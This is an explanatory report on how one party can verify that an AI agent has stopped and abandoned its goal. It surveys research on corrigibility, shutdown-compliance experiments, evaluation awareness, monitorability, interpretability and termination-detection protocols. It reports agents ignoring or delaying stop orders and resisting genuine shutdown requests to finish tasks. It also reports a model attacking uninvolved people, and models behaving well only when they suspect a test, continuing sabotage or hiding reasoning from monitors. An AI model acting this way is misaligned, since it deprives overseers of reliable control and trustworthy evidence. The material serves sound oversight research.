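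### Language models that read each other's code

Early attempts at reading code went badly. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played at random.

Language models read code much better than those entrants did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models read the code of 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. This is close to what the receiver of a stand-down needs to know, which is whether the other side will keep the peace if the receiver does. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time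 when they had scrambled nearly all the names in the code. Programs that involved chance were harder to predict.

That is impressive, but it is weak evidence for a receiver with a lot to lose. If the model is wrong equally often in both directions, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 88/12, or about 7. The harbour in the first section needed a ratio of 99. Newer models would probably do better on the same programs, which are short and not written to deceive.

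Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds in each of ten stages and could read each other's code. Between stages, the model could read the opponent's last program and write a new one of its own. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

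Only the deceivers made much use of feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two kinds. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, they relied more on how the opponent had behaved, though they could still read the code.

The researchers also calculated which kind of agent would take over if the more successful kinds became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperators or the deceivers could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a more complicated game, where players collected coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers always took over. Visible code therefore did not guarantee cooperation, even with perfect transparency and only two players.

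Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other player or keeps it all. A language model reads both players' strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Each of nine strategies played all nine, including itself, in both roles. Mirror, which splits the money only with strategies that would split it with Mirror, won. The strategy that always kept all the money came last, and the one that always split it came second to last.

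Four of the nine strategies took from the one that always shared. One did so on the principle that unconditional generosity helps exploiters. PrudentBot poses the same danger to a sender that stands down whatever the other side does. A strategy called Chivalry instead took from any player that would exploit the generous. If enough players did the same, an unconditional stand-down would be much safer.

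Being easy to read was also important. Glass calculates that, with a sum of 60, receiving a share was worth about five times what giving one cost, so a cooperative player that others misread as selfish lost far more than it could save by being stingy. But unlike a real sender, a player in this tournament could not display one strategy and follow another, because the text was the player.

### Judges and joint successors

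If two agents cannot read each other, a more capable system might be able to read both. The two firms could pay for an AI judge with far more computing power than either agent. The judge would examine each agent and report whether its stand-down was sincere, but it would not need the power to punish. If the firms built the judge together, each could check that the other had not biased it.

The main drawback is the resources the judge requires. It must remain much more capable than the systems it examines, so it has to improve whenever they do, and the arrangement makes sense only if the stand-down saves more resources than the judge uses. A judge capable enough to detect deception by either side might also be able to overpower both, which would create a new risk for them.

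Using a go-between that each side already trusts would take less effort. For example, one agent might trust a second because they share components, and the second might trust a third after years of dealings, so the first could rely on what the second says about the third. But errors add up along the chain. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, both links are right only about 90% of the time.

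The two sides could also replace their agents with one that they build together. Both would watch its design and training, then hand over to it the accounts and tools that the old agents used. Neither side would have to understand the other's old agent, and they could choose a design for the new one that is simple enough for both to understand. If the new agent were a neural network, they still couldn't predict its behavior perfectly from knowing how it was trained. Either side could also secretly keep a copy of its old agent, so the replacement is only as reassuring as the evidence that the old agents are gone.

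All of these schemes need both sides to take part, which is more likely with a stand-down than with a threat. The other side usually wants to find out whether it can safely relax, but it has little reason to help make a threat against itself believable.

### Checking each action

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) check what the agent does, which avoids the problem of working out what it is thinking. The two parties first write a contract in a formal language, with clauses that must hold at every moment. The agent then works inside a sealed environment called the Airlock, which is its only route to the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a proof that the action respects the clauses. A small program checks the proof, and the action does not run if the proof is wrong.

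The Airlock itself works out what the agent has to prove. Let C(s) mean that the state s satisfies the clauses, and let D(s, s′) mean that the action could take the system from s to s′, whether midway through the action or at its end. The agent must show that

for every active state s that fits what it can see and satisfies C, and every s′ with D(s, s′), C(s′) holds.

The agent must therefore allow for everything it cannot see and every result the action might have. It must also show that the tool's description, D, covers the action. Otherwise, an action missing from D would pass automatically, because D would list no bad results for it.

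In the paper's main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a rating of at least 7, and send the passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the booking fails because the agent cannot prove that the hotel's rating is high enough. Later, it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to a fraudulent address, and that fails too. Neither action has a valid proof, so the Airlock does not need to detect greed or fraud.

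The Airlock also holds €300 in escrow, so neither party can touch the money until the contract settles. When the agent proves that it has made the bookings and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency without needing the family's approval. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

The same arrangement could help the two firms. A clause could forbid the agent to contact the rival's catalogue, and the agent could keep paying invoices by proving that each payment goes elsewhere. The agent would have to prove something only when it acts, which is what the receiver of a stand-down would want. If the rival had agreed to pay for an orderly shutdown of the forty helpers, escrow could hold the money until the agent proved from the records that all of them had ended, so neither firm would have to go first.

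Ciliberto and colleagues prove that once the contract starts, its clauses hold at every instant until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The proof relies on four assumptions, none of which concerns the agent's intentions:

- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The descriptions of the tools include everything the tools might do.
- The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses already hold, and keeps them true between the agent's actions.
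- The Airlock runs as designed.

These assumptions guarantee only that the Airlock's picture of the world satisfies the clauses. The world itself is safe only if that picture is accurate and the clauses express what the parties want. For example, the parties might require a flight and a hotel but forget to require that their dates match. Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical testing to future work, including tests of whether agents can find proofs quickly enough to be useful.

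Isolation is probably the hardest condition for a stand-down to meet. The agent must be able to act only through the Airlock, and Ciliberto and colleagues develop the method for one agent under one contract. The forty helpers are already running on other machines, and the trading firm could start a second agent outside the Airlock. The rival would get a very strong guarantee about the first agent, but it would still want the penalty clause because the guarantee wouldn't cover the firm.

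Such a contract would be even harder for the harbour to use. An Airlock aboard each boat could require a proof before the charge was armed, but the operator would have had to install it before the attack, and the harbour to inspect it. Jamming would cause the same trouble as it did for the geographical lock.

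## Stopping when told and dropping the goal

The Airlock limits what an agent can do, whatever the agent is trying to achieve. Most agents work without one, so a receiver has to ask whether the agent itself will stop when told to and whether it still has the goal. The trading firm's agent could obey an order to stop but keep the catalogue on its task list for the next time someone starts it. It could also drop the catalogue for good but still resist a shutdown because it has invoices to pay.

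Researchers have run tens of thousands of trials to measure whether systems obey stop orders, but their methods for checking whether a system has dropped its goal are much weaker.

### Corrigibility

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Soares and colleagues proposed five conditions for this in 2015, which Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases roughly as follows:

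1. The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. Any sub-agents or successors that it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. While nobody presses the button, it pursues its ordinary goal.

The condition on sub-agents and successors matters most for a stand-down. Without it, the trading firm's agent could obey perfectly and leave behind forty helpers that ignore the order. Even if each helper independently had a 99% chance of obeying, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one went on copying. The next section covers work that continues in this way.

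A corrigible agent also keeps its goal, since the conditions require it to keep pursuing the goal until someone presses the button. The agent should start copying again if the firm restarts it the next morning with the same instructions. Corrigibility therefore gives the operator control over the agent, but the receiver can rely on that control only as far as it trusts the operator.

It is also hard to build. An agent that is trying to achieve something usually has a reason to stay switched on. Nayebi considers agents that maximise a single score, in worlds where they can switch themselves off, tamper with the score, or cause catastrophes that the score happens to reward. No single score can meet all five conditions in every such world. Nayebi's own design uses five scores in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible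 effects and, last of all, doing the task. In the simplest version, the agent can act at once, wait for permission or switch itself off. Nayebi proves that it always waits if the weights on the scores are far enough apart, and the condition for deference is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅.

Here α₁ is the weight on deference, α₃ on truthfulness, α₄ on caution and α₅ on the task, and B is the task's maximum value. The inequality means that the agent loses more by failing to defer than it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task combined. A more valuable task therefore requires a heavier weight on deference, and the proof does not cover a task of unlimited value.

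Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether the agent will ever break the conditions. This doesn't rule out a proof about a particular agent, such as a short program written to be easy to check. Checking also becomes feasible over a limited number of steps, which may be enough for a receiver. The harbour could safely let its gun crews sleep if it knew that the boats would not attack before morning.

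### Asking an agent to stop

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam measured how agents respond to unenforced requests. In one experiment, an agent had to log in to a server and check how much disk space was free. The login notice prohibited access by AI agents and asked them to disconnect and tell their operators. The agent's password worked, so nothing prevented it from ignoring the notice.

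Each model made 20 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini obeyed the notice and withdrew every time, while GPT-4o withdrew 15 times and Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 times. A fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly produced garbled output. It reached the notice in only three attempts and carried on in all of them. The notice clearly caused the withdrawals, because without it the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 attempts.

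Stopping agents that had already started was harder. Munirathinam had them run a longer check of the server's health and told them to halt once they had issued one or two commands. The order appeared at the end of a command's output in half of the runs and as a message in the conversation in the other half. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did not stop in any of the 40 runs. They issued about 2.5 more commands on average, which was nearly all of the remaining work.

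The agents never mentioned the orders that appeared in command output. They acknowledged every order that came as a message, but typically only after finishing the job. A receiver should therefore not treat "order received" as a sign that the agent has stopped. Munirathinam notes that some of these agents may have been finishing a short, harmless task rather than defying the order. But if the boats finished their attack before stopping, they would still harm the harbour.

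When Munirathinam repeated the experiment with the order in the command output, GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none of the runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20.

Munirathinam then took the decision to stop away from the agent. A program around the agent read every result before the agent saw it, and ended the session as soon as the order to stop appeared. This worked in 120 of 120 runs with six models, compared with 28 of 120 when the agents could choose. The program ended the session whatever the model would have done, so these runs, on a mock task, show that the software works but provide no evidence about the models. The program also controls only agents that run inside it, so it would not stop a helper that the trading firm's agent had started on a rented machine.

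### Signed requests and newer models

Most of those models are now old, and they had no way to check who had sent the order. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models that could check. They took recordings of agents at work, cut each one off partway through, inserted a shutdown request and asked the model what it would do next. The model's instructions identified a trusted operator, and the model could ask for a check of the request's signature before it stopped, postponed or refused.

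The recordings came from three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (jobs to do by typing commands) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with AI agents). Each collection supplied 50 tasks or sessions. Combining these with six wordings of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models gave 63,000 tests.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. These rates are far lower than those of the two OpenAI models in Munirathinam's experiment, although the tasks and the way of delivering the request were different. Failure rates varied widely between models, most clearly on Terminal-Bench. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests there without signatures, and others in which they planted a false shutdown request in a file or database result that the agent had to read.

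| Model | Failed to comply, signature check available | Failed to comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

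When requests were unsigned, the models that stopped most readily for their operator also tended to stop for an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly every real request and 26 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests but obeyed every signed one in these tests, which suggests that it ignored requests because it could not verify the sender, not because it was resisting shutdown. That is arguably the right behaviour for an agent that strangers may try to stop, but an operator who wants a reliable stand-down should set up signed orders in advance.

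Some disobedience remained even with signatures. In 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, the model had asked for the check and learned that the request was genuine. These cases make up less than 1% of all SWE-chat tests, but doubt about the sender can hardly explain them.

Another AI model classified the agents' written reasons for disobeying. In 38.6% of the disobedient responses on Terminal-Bench, the agent called the request suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, which seldom used the signature check. In another 22.0%, the agent put the task first, as it did in 25.8% of those on SWE-chat. On SWE-bench, the agent argued that the work was nearly finished in 14.4% and gave no reason in 52.1%. Kimi treated a warning that its budget was running out as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues caution that these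 labels do not establish the agents' real motives.

One of the six requests was close to a stand-down order: the agent was told that the team had cancelled the task and would not use its changes. This request met the least resistance in all three collections. On SWE-chat, the resistance rate was only 0.3%, compared with 2.7% for a plain order to stop. A likely explanation is that cancelling the task removes the reason to finish it, whereas an order to stop leaves the agent with a goal it has not reached. If so, an operator calling off an attack should order its boats to turn round and also tell them that the mission is over.

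Even a perfect score on these tests would leave important gaps in the evidence. Each test recorded a model's response to one request and blocked any further commands, so a model could answer "terminate" without any process ending. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send the request would also have passed.

### What could show that the goal has gone

When an agent agrees to stop, the description of its task is usually still in the conversation. An agent can hold a goal in text like this, in saved notes and schedules, or in the learned weights of its network. Goals held in text are easier to remove. The trading firm can delete the instruction to copy the catalogue, delete the agent's notes and start the same model afresh. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals of this kind, and they warn that agents might resist more strongly when pursuing harmful goals acquired in training. The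 firm could not remove such a goal by editing a file, and might not know it was there.

The easiest way to find out whether an agent has stood down is to ask it, but its answer may not match its conduct. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with models from other companies.

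A model in that position need not be lying. It may answer a question about harm accurately and then fail to use the answer when it acts. Either way, the receiver learns little from the right answer if an agent that is still copying would also give it, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1.

Another approach is to infer the goal from what the agent does. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, developed a method for customers who want to know whether an agent is still working on a job it promised to do. The observer knows the goal and sees every action, and the method works like this:

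1. Find the landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. A boat attacking a ship in a harbour with one entrance, for example, must at some point be in that entrance.
2. After each action, estimate how far the agent still is from the goal and from its next landmarks.
3. Count the actions that bring it no closer.
4. Conclude that the agent has abandoned the goal if that count exceeds θ times the number of actions observed, where θ is the share of wasted actions that the customer will tolerate.

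The method also reports abandonment if the agent does something irreversible that puts the goal out of reach.

In one example, an aeroplane delivering two boxes makes nine moves, two of which are a pointless flight out and back. With θ at 0.3, the customer tolerates 2.7 wasted moves, so the aeroplane still counts as committed. In another, a truck makes two unnecessary stops on its way to a delivery. With θ at zero, the method classifies the truck as having abandoned the job, although its next move takes it to the right address.

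That mistake would do a customer little harm, perhaps causing an unnecessary phone call. At the harbour it could be disastrous, because the guns would stop firing while the boats were taking a longer route. The harbour's defenders should therefore set θ high and accept that they will take longer to recognise a real stand-down.

The method is better at detecting that an agent has turned to something else than at detecting that it has stopped. An agent that does nothing wastes no actions, so the count never rises and the method never reports that the agent has given up. If the trading firm's agent stopped copying and did nothing else, the method would keep classifying it as committed.

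Pereira and colleagues report that the method detected abandonment in nearly all of their cases. But they tested it on 30 problems, using plans from standard planning software that was not designed to mislead an observer. The rival would also see much less than their observer does, because it sees only the requests that reach its own servers and not what the forty helpers are doing elsewhere. The most useful part for a receiver may be the check for irreversible actions, since a boat that has burned too much fuel to reach the harbour is harmless whatever its goal.

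### Looking inside the model

A developer can also examine a network's internal activity while it works. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this to find out whether its models recognise tests. An investigator reviews each transcript using tools for interpreting the network, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readings link the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32% for the earlier model Opus 5.

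This could in principle reveal something that a model neither writes down nor admits, and might one day help to find a hidden goal. But finding a goal is easier than showing that there is none. Suppose inspectors detect a retained goal in 80% of the agents that have one, and wrongly report one in 5% of the agents that don't. A clean result is then 4.75 times (95/20) as likely if the goal is gone as if it remains. Even if the inspectors missed only one retained goal in 100, the ratio would be 95, below the 99 that the harbour needed in the first section.

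The inspectors also need to know what to look for. The trading firm could tell them that the agent's goal was to copy a price catalogue, and they could then check whether its readings still show that goal when prices come up. They would find it much harder to check for a goal that nobody has described. They also need access to the network itself. Many senders would refuse to give an opponent that access, so a neutral inspector might have to carry out the inspection.

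### An agent that knows it is watched

The main objection to this evidence is that an agent may stop only because it knows someone is watching. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, warns that a system that can both deceive and recognise tests could look harmless during testing and behave differently afterwards. The trading firm's agent has an obvious clue that it is being watched, because the rival keeps closing its accounts. If the agent stops, it may have dropped the goal or it may be waiting for the rival to lose interest. A later section discusses the second possibility.

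Models increasingly consider whether they are being tested. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 10 to 15% of behavioural audits, up from 1 to 3% for earlier models. When Apollo Research examined Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model mentioned tests so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments, according to Anthropic's report on the model, which *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes.

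In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news report 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives some of the results. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them that a monitor was watching.

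Written reasoning may also leave out more than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems AISI had seen earlier models solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes. If a receiver reads an agent's reasoning and finds no mention of the catalogue, it can conclude less from this than it could have a year ago.

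Suppose that a model which had secretly kept its goal would behave well in every run where it considered that it might be in a test, and would resume the goal in all the others. If it considered this in 96% of runs, a single clean run would have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.96, or about 1.04, which is almost no evidence that the model had dropped the goal. Further runs would add nothing if the same details revealed the test every time.

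That is the worst case, and it probably overstates the problem, because a model can consider that something may be a test without concluding that it is. If a model suspected a test just as often in real work, it would also behave well there just as often, so its good behaviour in tests would be a fair guide. The danger comes from a difference between the two settings. Cheema complains that Anthropic has published little or nothing on how awareness of a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in direction or size. A receiver would need that information more than the 43% or the 96%.

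Testers can reduce the difference by making their tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably tell from those of real use. Biyani and colleagues had two AI judges estimate the chance that a conversation came from a test. The judges gave the developers' sessions an average of 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it. Genuine conversations in another collection averaged 0.81, so the sessions did not stand out as tests even then. Still, the increase suggests that a shutdown request is a strong hint that a conversation is a test. The agents under test were also different models from the judges and may have noticed different clues.

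Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internals so that they can directly change how aware a model is of being tested. A model's good behaviour would be more convincing if it stayed the same when that awareness was reduced.

Bad behaviour in a test is much more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation. If the trading firm's agent goes back to copying during a trial, the rival has good reason to keep closing accounts. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, neither tried to sabotage safety research on its own initiative, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved well because they recognised the tests. Mythos Preview also continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. So a model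 that doesn't start something harmful may still continue it once it is under way, which is the relevant risk in a stand-down.

### Intent and conduct

Governments faced a similar problem long before there were AI agents. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines which AI agreements states could verify. It counts an agreement as verifiable in theory only if keeping or breaking it would leave evidence that the other side could discover. Rules about where particular objects are meet this standard, but declarations of intent do not. Harack and colleagues think such declarations can help build norms, but they exclude agreements solely about beliefs or intentions.

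A neural network differs from a government in that engineers can record everything that happens inside the network while it runs, whereas nobody can record a foreign minister's thoughts. If engineers learned to interpret those records fully, an agent's goals might become as observable as a boat's position. Today's methods are far from that, but even a partial reading can give a receiver useful evidence, especially when it reveals a goal that the sender had denied.

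But even a perfect reading would show only the agent's goals at that moment. The trading firm can give its agent the old goal again by typing one sentence. Proof that a language model has dropped a goal would therefore be worth less than it seems, because the receiver would still have to trust the operator not to restore it.

Senders can often replace a claim about intent with one about conduct. The harbour can use radar to check "none of our boats will come within ten miles of you", but it cannot check "we no longer want to attack you". The trading firm could promise that no price requests from its machines will reach the rival after midnight. The rival can see whether requests arrive, but it may not be able to tell which ones are the firm's.

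Claims about conduct can be hard to check too. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of serious effort. But they think verification could work for computing in data centres within those five years. A receiver facing boats will probably have to rely on what it can see from outside for some time.

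Intent matters most where the sender can quickly replace whatever it gives up, as the trading firm's agent can. But the rival has no reliable way to find out whether the agent still has the goal. The firm can instead try to prove that it has revoked the agent's authority, that every helper has finished and that no copying job is still scheduled.

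## Work that continues after the agent has stopped

The copying can continue even if the trading firm truthfully confirms to its rival that the service hosting the agent has acknowledged the cancellation, that the firm has revoked the agent's access token, and that the agent's process has exited.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how an agent's work can continue after it has stopped. Before the shutdown, the agent makes a reservation with an outside provider and puts a message in a durable queue, which holds messages until some program collects them. The cancellation, the revocation and the exit then all succeed. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker process on another machine can still collect it and turn the reservation into a real action. For the trading firm, the reservation might be for an hour on a rented data-collection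 service, and the action might be 10,000 price requests.

Each confirmation that an agent has stopped proves less than it seems to. In MCP, which agents use to reach tools, and A2A, which they use to pass work to each other, a cancellation is a request to stop and does not prove that the work has ended. Revoking a token disables that token, but the agent may already have used it to obtain other credentials or to start a job that never checks it again. When a process exits, that shows only that one process has ended. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used agent frameworks fully kept the guarantee implied by their stop controls, that nothing more takes effect while a run is paused, cancelled or timed out.

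Stopping an agent can start new work. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, gives the example of a program that begins a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. Engineers often build these triggers for good reasons, such as restarting a job after a crash. If one of the forty helpers watches the firm's agent in this way, the firm has to disable that trigger before stopping the agent.

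Lu proposes recording all the work that each agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions it uses, and keeping these records where the agents cannot alter them. A shutdown controller then uses the records to cancel tasks, disable schedules and revoke access in a safe order. Lu designed this for test environments, where the evaluators can set up the record-keeping before the agent runs. The trading firm would have needed to do the same before its agent started the first helper.

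### Six places to halt an agent

Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent.

| Where | Who usually controls it | Why the halt is partial |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Other programs may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued |
| The agent's connections to tools and services | The firm using the agent | The agent's program may try again or find another route |
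| The server running the agent's program | The firm or its cloud company | Someone can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The agent's program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The processors under the model | The chip maker or a regulator | Export controls govern who can acquire chips, not who can run them |
| The power supply | The utility or data centre | Effects on other systems remain |

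Cutting the power can corrupt the logs, although it looks like the most decisive way to stop an agent. A firm that did this might lose the evidence it needed to convince its rival that the agent had stopped.

The people with the legal authority to stop a system often lack the ability to stop it. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that has reason to think its high-risk AI system presents a risk must suspend its own use and notify others. Perez points out that the Act specifies who must tell whom, but requires nobody to confirm that the system has stopped running. A company that puts its own name on such a system takes over the provider's legal duties, even if the original developer still operates the model. These duties can therefore pass to a company less able to stop the system.

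Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None of those in force covers the servers, processors or power supply that a deployed agent runs on. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI. Nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Among the incidents where a stop was possible but did not happen, those involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to stop the system.

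Voluntary cooperation can fill some of this gap. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, but one participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything". Perez wants everyone whose help would be needed to stop the system to be bound by a plan before it is deployed. The trading firm could do this by contract, paying its cloud company and its data-collection service a little more to stop jobs on request and confirm in writing that they have done so.

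### Knowing when the last job has ended

Computer scientists have worked since at least 1980 on how to tell when a computation spread across many machines has finished. Mittal, Venkatesan and Peri give the usual definition, which is that the computation has finished when every process is passive and every channel between processes is empty. A passive process has nothing to do, but a new message can make it active again.

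The channels between servers must also be empty, a condition that is easy to overlook. If server A sends a copying job to server B and then finishes, A can truthfully report that it has no work left. While the job is still on its way, B can truthfully report that it is idle and its queue is empty. Someone relying on these two reports could wrongly conclude that all work has stopped. Similar reports from other servers would not help, because none would include the job in transit.

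An obvious solution is to count messages and check that the servers have received as many as they have sent. The methods of Mattern (1987), in *Algorithms for distributed termination detection*, are all based on counting, but the servers share no common clock, and messages can take any length of time and arrive out of order. This makes a simple count unreliable. Imagine an inspector who visits three servers in turn:

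1. The inspector finds A idle. It has sent and received nothing.
2. C, which is still busy, sends a job to A. This wakes A, which sends a different job to B. B receives this job and completes it.
3. The inspector finds B idle. It has received one job and sent none.
4. C finishes its work. The inspector finds it idle, having sent one job and received none.

The inspector has counted one job sent and one received, and found every server idle, yet A is still working. The totals match only because the inspector counted the sending of one job and the receipt of another. A second round would reveal the mistake, because the totals would be two sent and two received. The inspector can safely conclude that the work has ended once two rounds in a row give the same totals, with as many jobs received as sent and every server idle at each visit.

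Dijkstra and Scholten proposed a different method in 1980, for work that spreads outward from a single starting point. Each process records which process brought it into the work. It reports back to that process only when it has finished its own work and every process it brought in has reported. When the starting process has finished and received all its reports, all the work is done. Misra and Chandy's *Termination Detection of Diffusing Computations in Communicating Sequential Processes* adapted the scheme to another way of writing parallel programs.

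This would suit the trading firm's agent and its forty helpers, if someone had built it into them from the start. A helper that crashed would never report, so the agent would wait forever, which is inconvenient for the firm but safe for the rival. A helper that falsely reported that it had finished would be much more dangerous.

The rival needs to know whether anything can still happen under the authority to copy prices. Even a correct finding that all the work has ended doesn't establish this. Every process could be idle, with no message in transit, and a timer could still be set to restart the copying at midnight. The firm's other work, such as paying invoices, doesn't matter to the rival, though it may mean that the firm's computers are never all idle.

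### Closing down one authority

Zhu and Wang designed a protocol to answer that narrower question. It requires every job, credential, timer and reservation to carry a record of the authority it runs under. If the firm had issued the copying work under version 7 of an authority, the protocol would go roughly as follows:

1. **Retire the authority and stop new grants.** A central ledger marks version 7 as retired. From that moment, nobody can use it to issue, pass on or widen a permission. In the same operation, the ledger fixes a list of every place the work could have reached and every job already sent from one provider to another.
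2. **Find the work that depends on it.** This includes jobs that are still in transit.
3. **Install fences.** A fence is a barrier at the point where an action takes effect, and it rejects anything sent under the withdrawn authority. Each provider installs its own.
4. **Account for every handoff.** Each job sent between providers has a unique identity and must end in exactly one way. Either the receiving provider accepts it and adds it to its records, or a fence rejects it, or it expires under an enforced deadline.
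5. **Collect signed certificates.** Each provider signs a statement about its fence, any remaining work and the jobs it has sent and received.
6. **Combine them.** A verifier checks that the certificates concern the same withdrawal, cover the whole list and agree about every handoff.

Step 4 avoids the inspector's mistake, because the verifier matches individual jobs rather than totals.

The agent's authority ends at one moment, but services install their fences later and at different times. If the firm retires version 7 at midnight and its data-collection service installs a fence at 00:04, the service might still accept a batch of price requests at 00:02. The protocol allows this if the service later signs a receipt showing exactly what it accepted and that it did so before the fence. The service must reject a batch that arrives at 00:05.

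The rival could therefore see price requests after midnight even if the firm has been honest. It could still see them at dawn, because a batch accepted at 00:02 may take hours to run. The rival should ask for the receipts and the time of the last fence, and check whether the requests it receives match the receipts. Any that don't match would be a reason to keep closing accounts.

Switching off everything the agent ever touched could stop legitimate work, although it would be simpler. In Zhu and Wang's example, the worker that collects the message also serves a second, independent authority. The protocol lets a job continue if another current authority is sufficient by itself. The provider has to record the change of authority and may not widen what the job does. If the job needed both authorities, it has to stop.

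This exception is sensible for managing computers, but it creates a loophole in a stand-down. If a second authority also permits copying prices, the firm can move the copying jobs to it. The certificate for version 7 would be correct, but the copying would continue. To show that it has given up the catalogue, the firm has to retire every authority that allows its agents to copy it.

### Three verdicts

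The verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and nothing can newly take effect under the old authority. "Not quiescent" means the verifier has found something that still could, such as a live job or an unaccounted-for handoff. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. A known problem takes priority over missing evidence, so one live job is enough for "not quiescent" even if half the providers have not replied.

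In the harbour, the rule would give "not quiescent" as long as radar showed the sixth boat attacking. If the guns sank that boat, the verdict would depend on the fifth, which is drifting with a dead engine. If the operator could not find out whether its charge was still live, the verdict would be "indeterminate". Proof that the other four had locked their charges would not change this, because the protocol does not decide by majority.

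The verifier does not decide by waiting, either. To justify this, Zhu and Wang compare a silent provider that has no work left with one that holds a delayed job due to run tomorrow. If the provider cannot list its jobs or block them, an observer has the same evidence in both cases. A verifier that stopped waiting and returned "quiescent" would be wrong in the second case. Returning "indeterminate" is never wrong, though in the first case it withholds a certificate that the sender should receive. An enforced deadline is different from a timeout because the provider will refuse to run the job after the deadline, whereas a timeout shows only that the verifier has stopped waiting.

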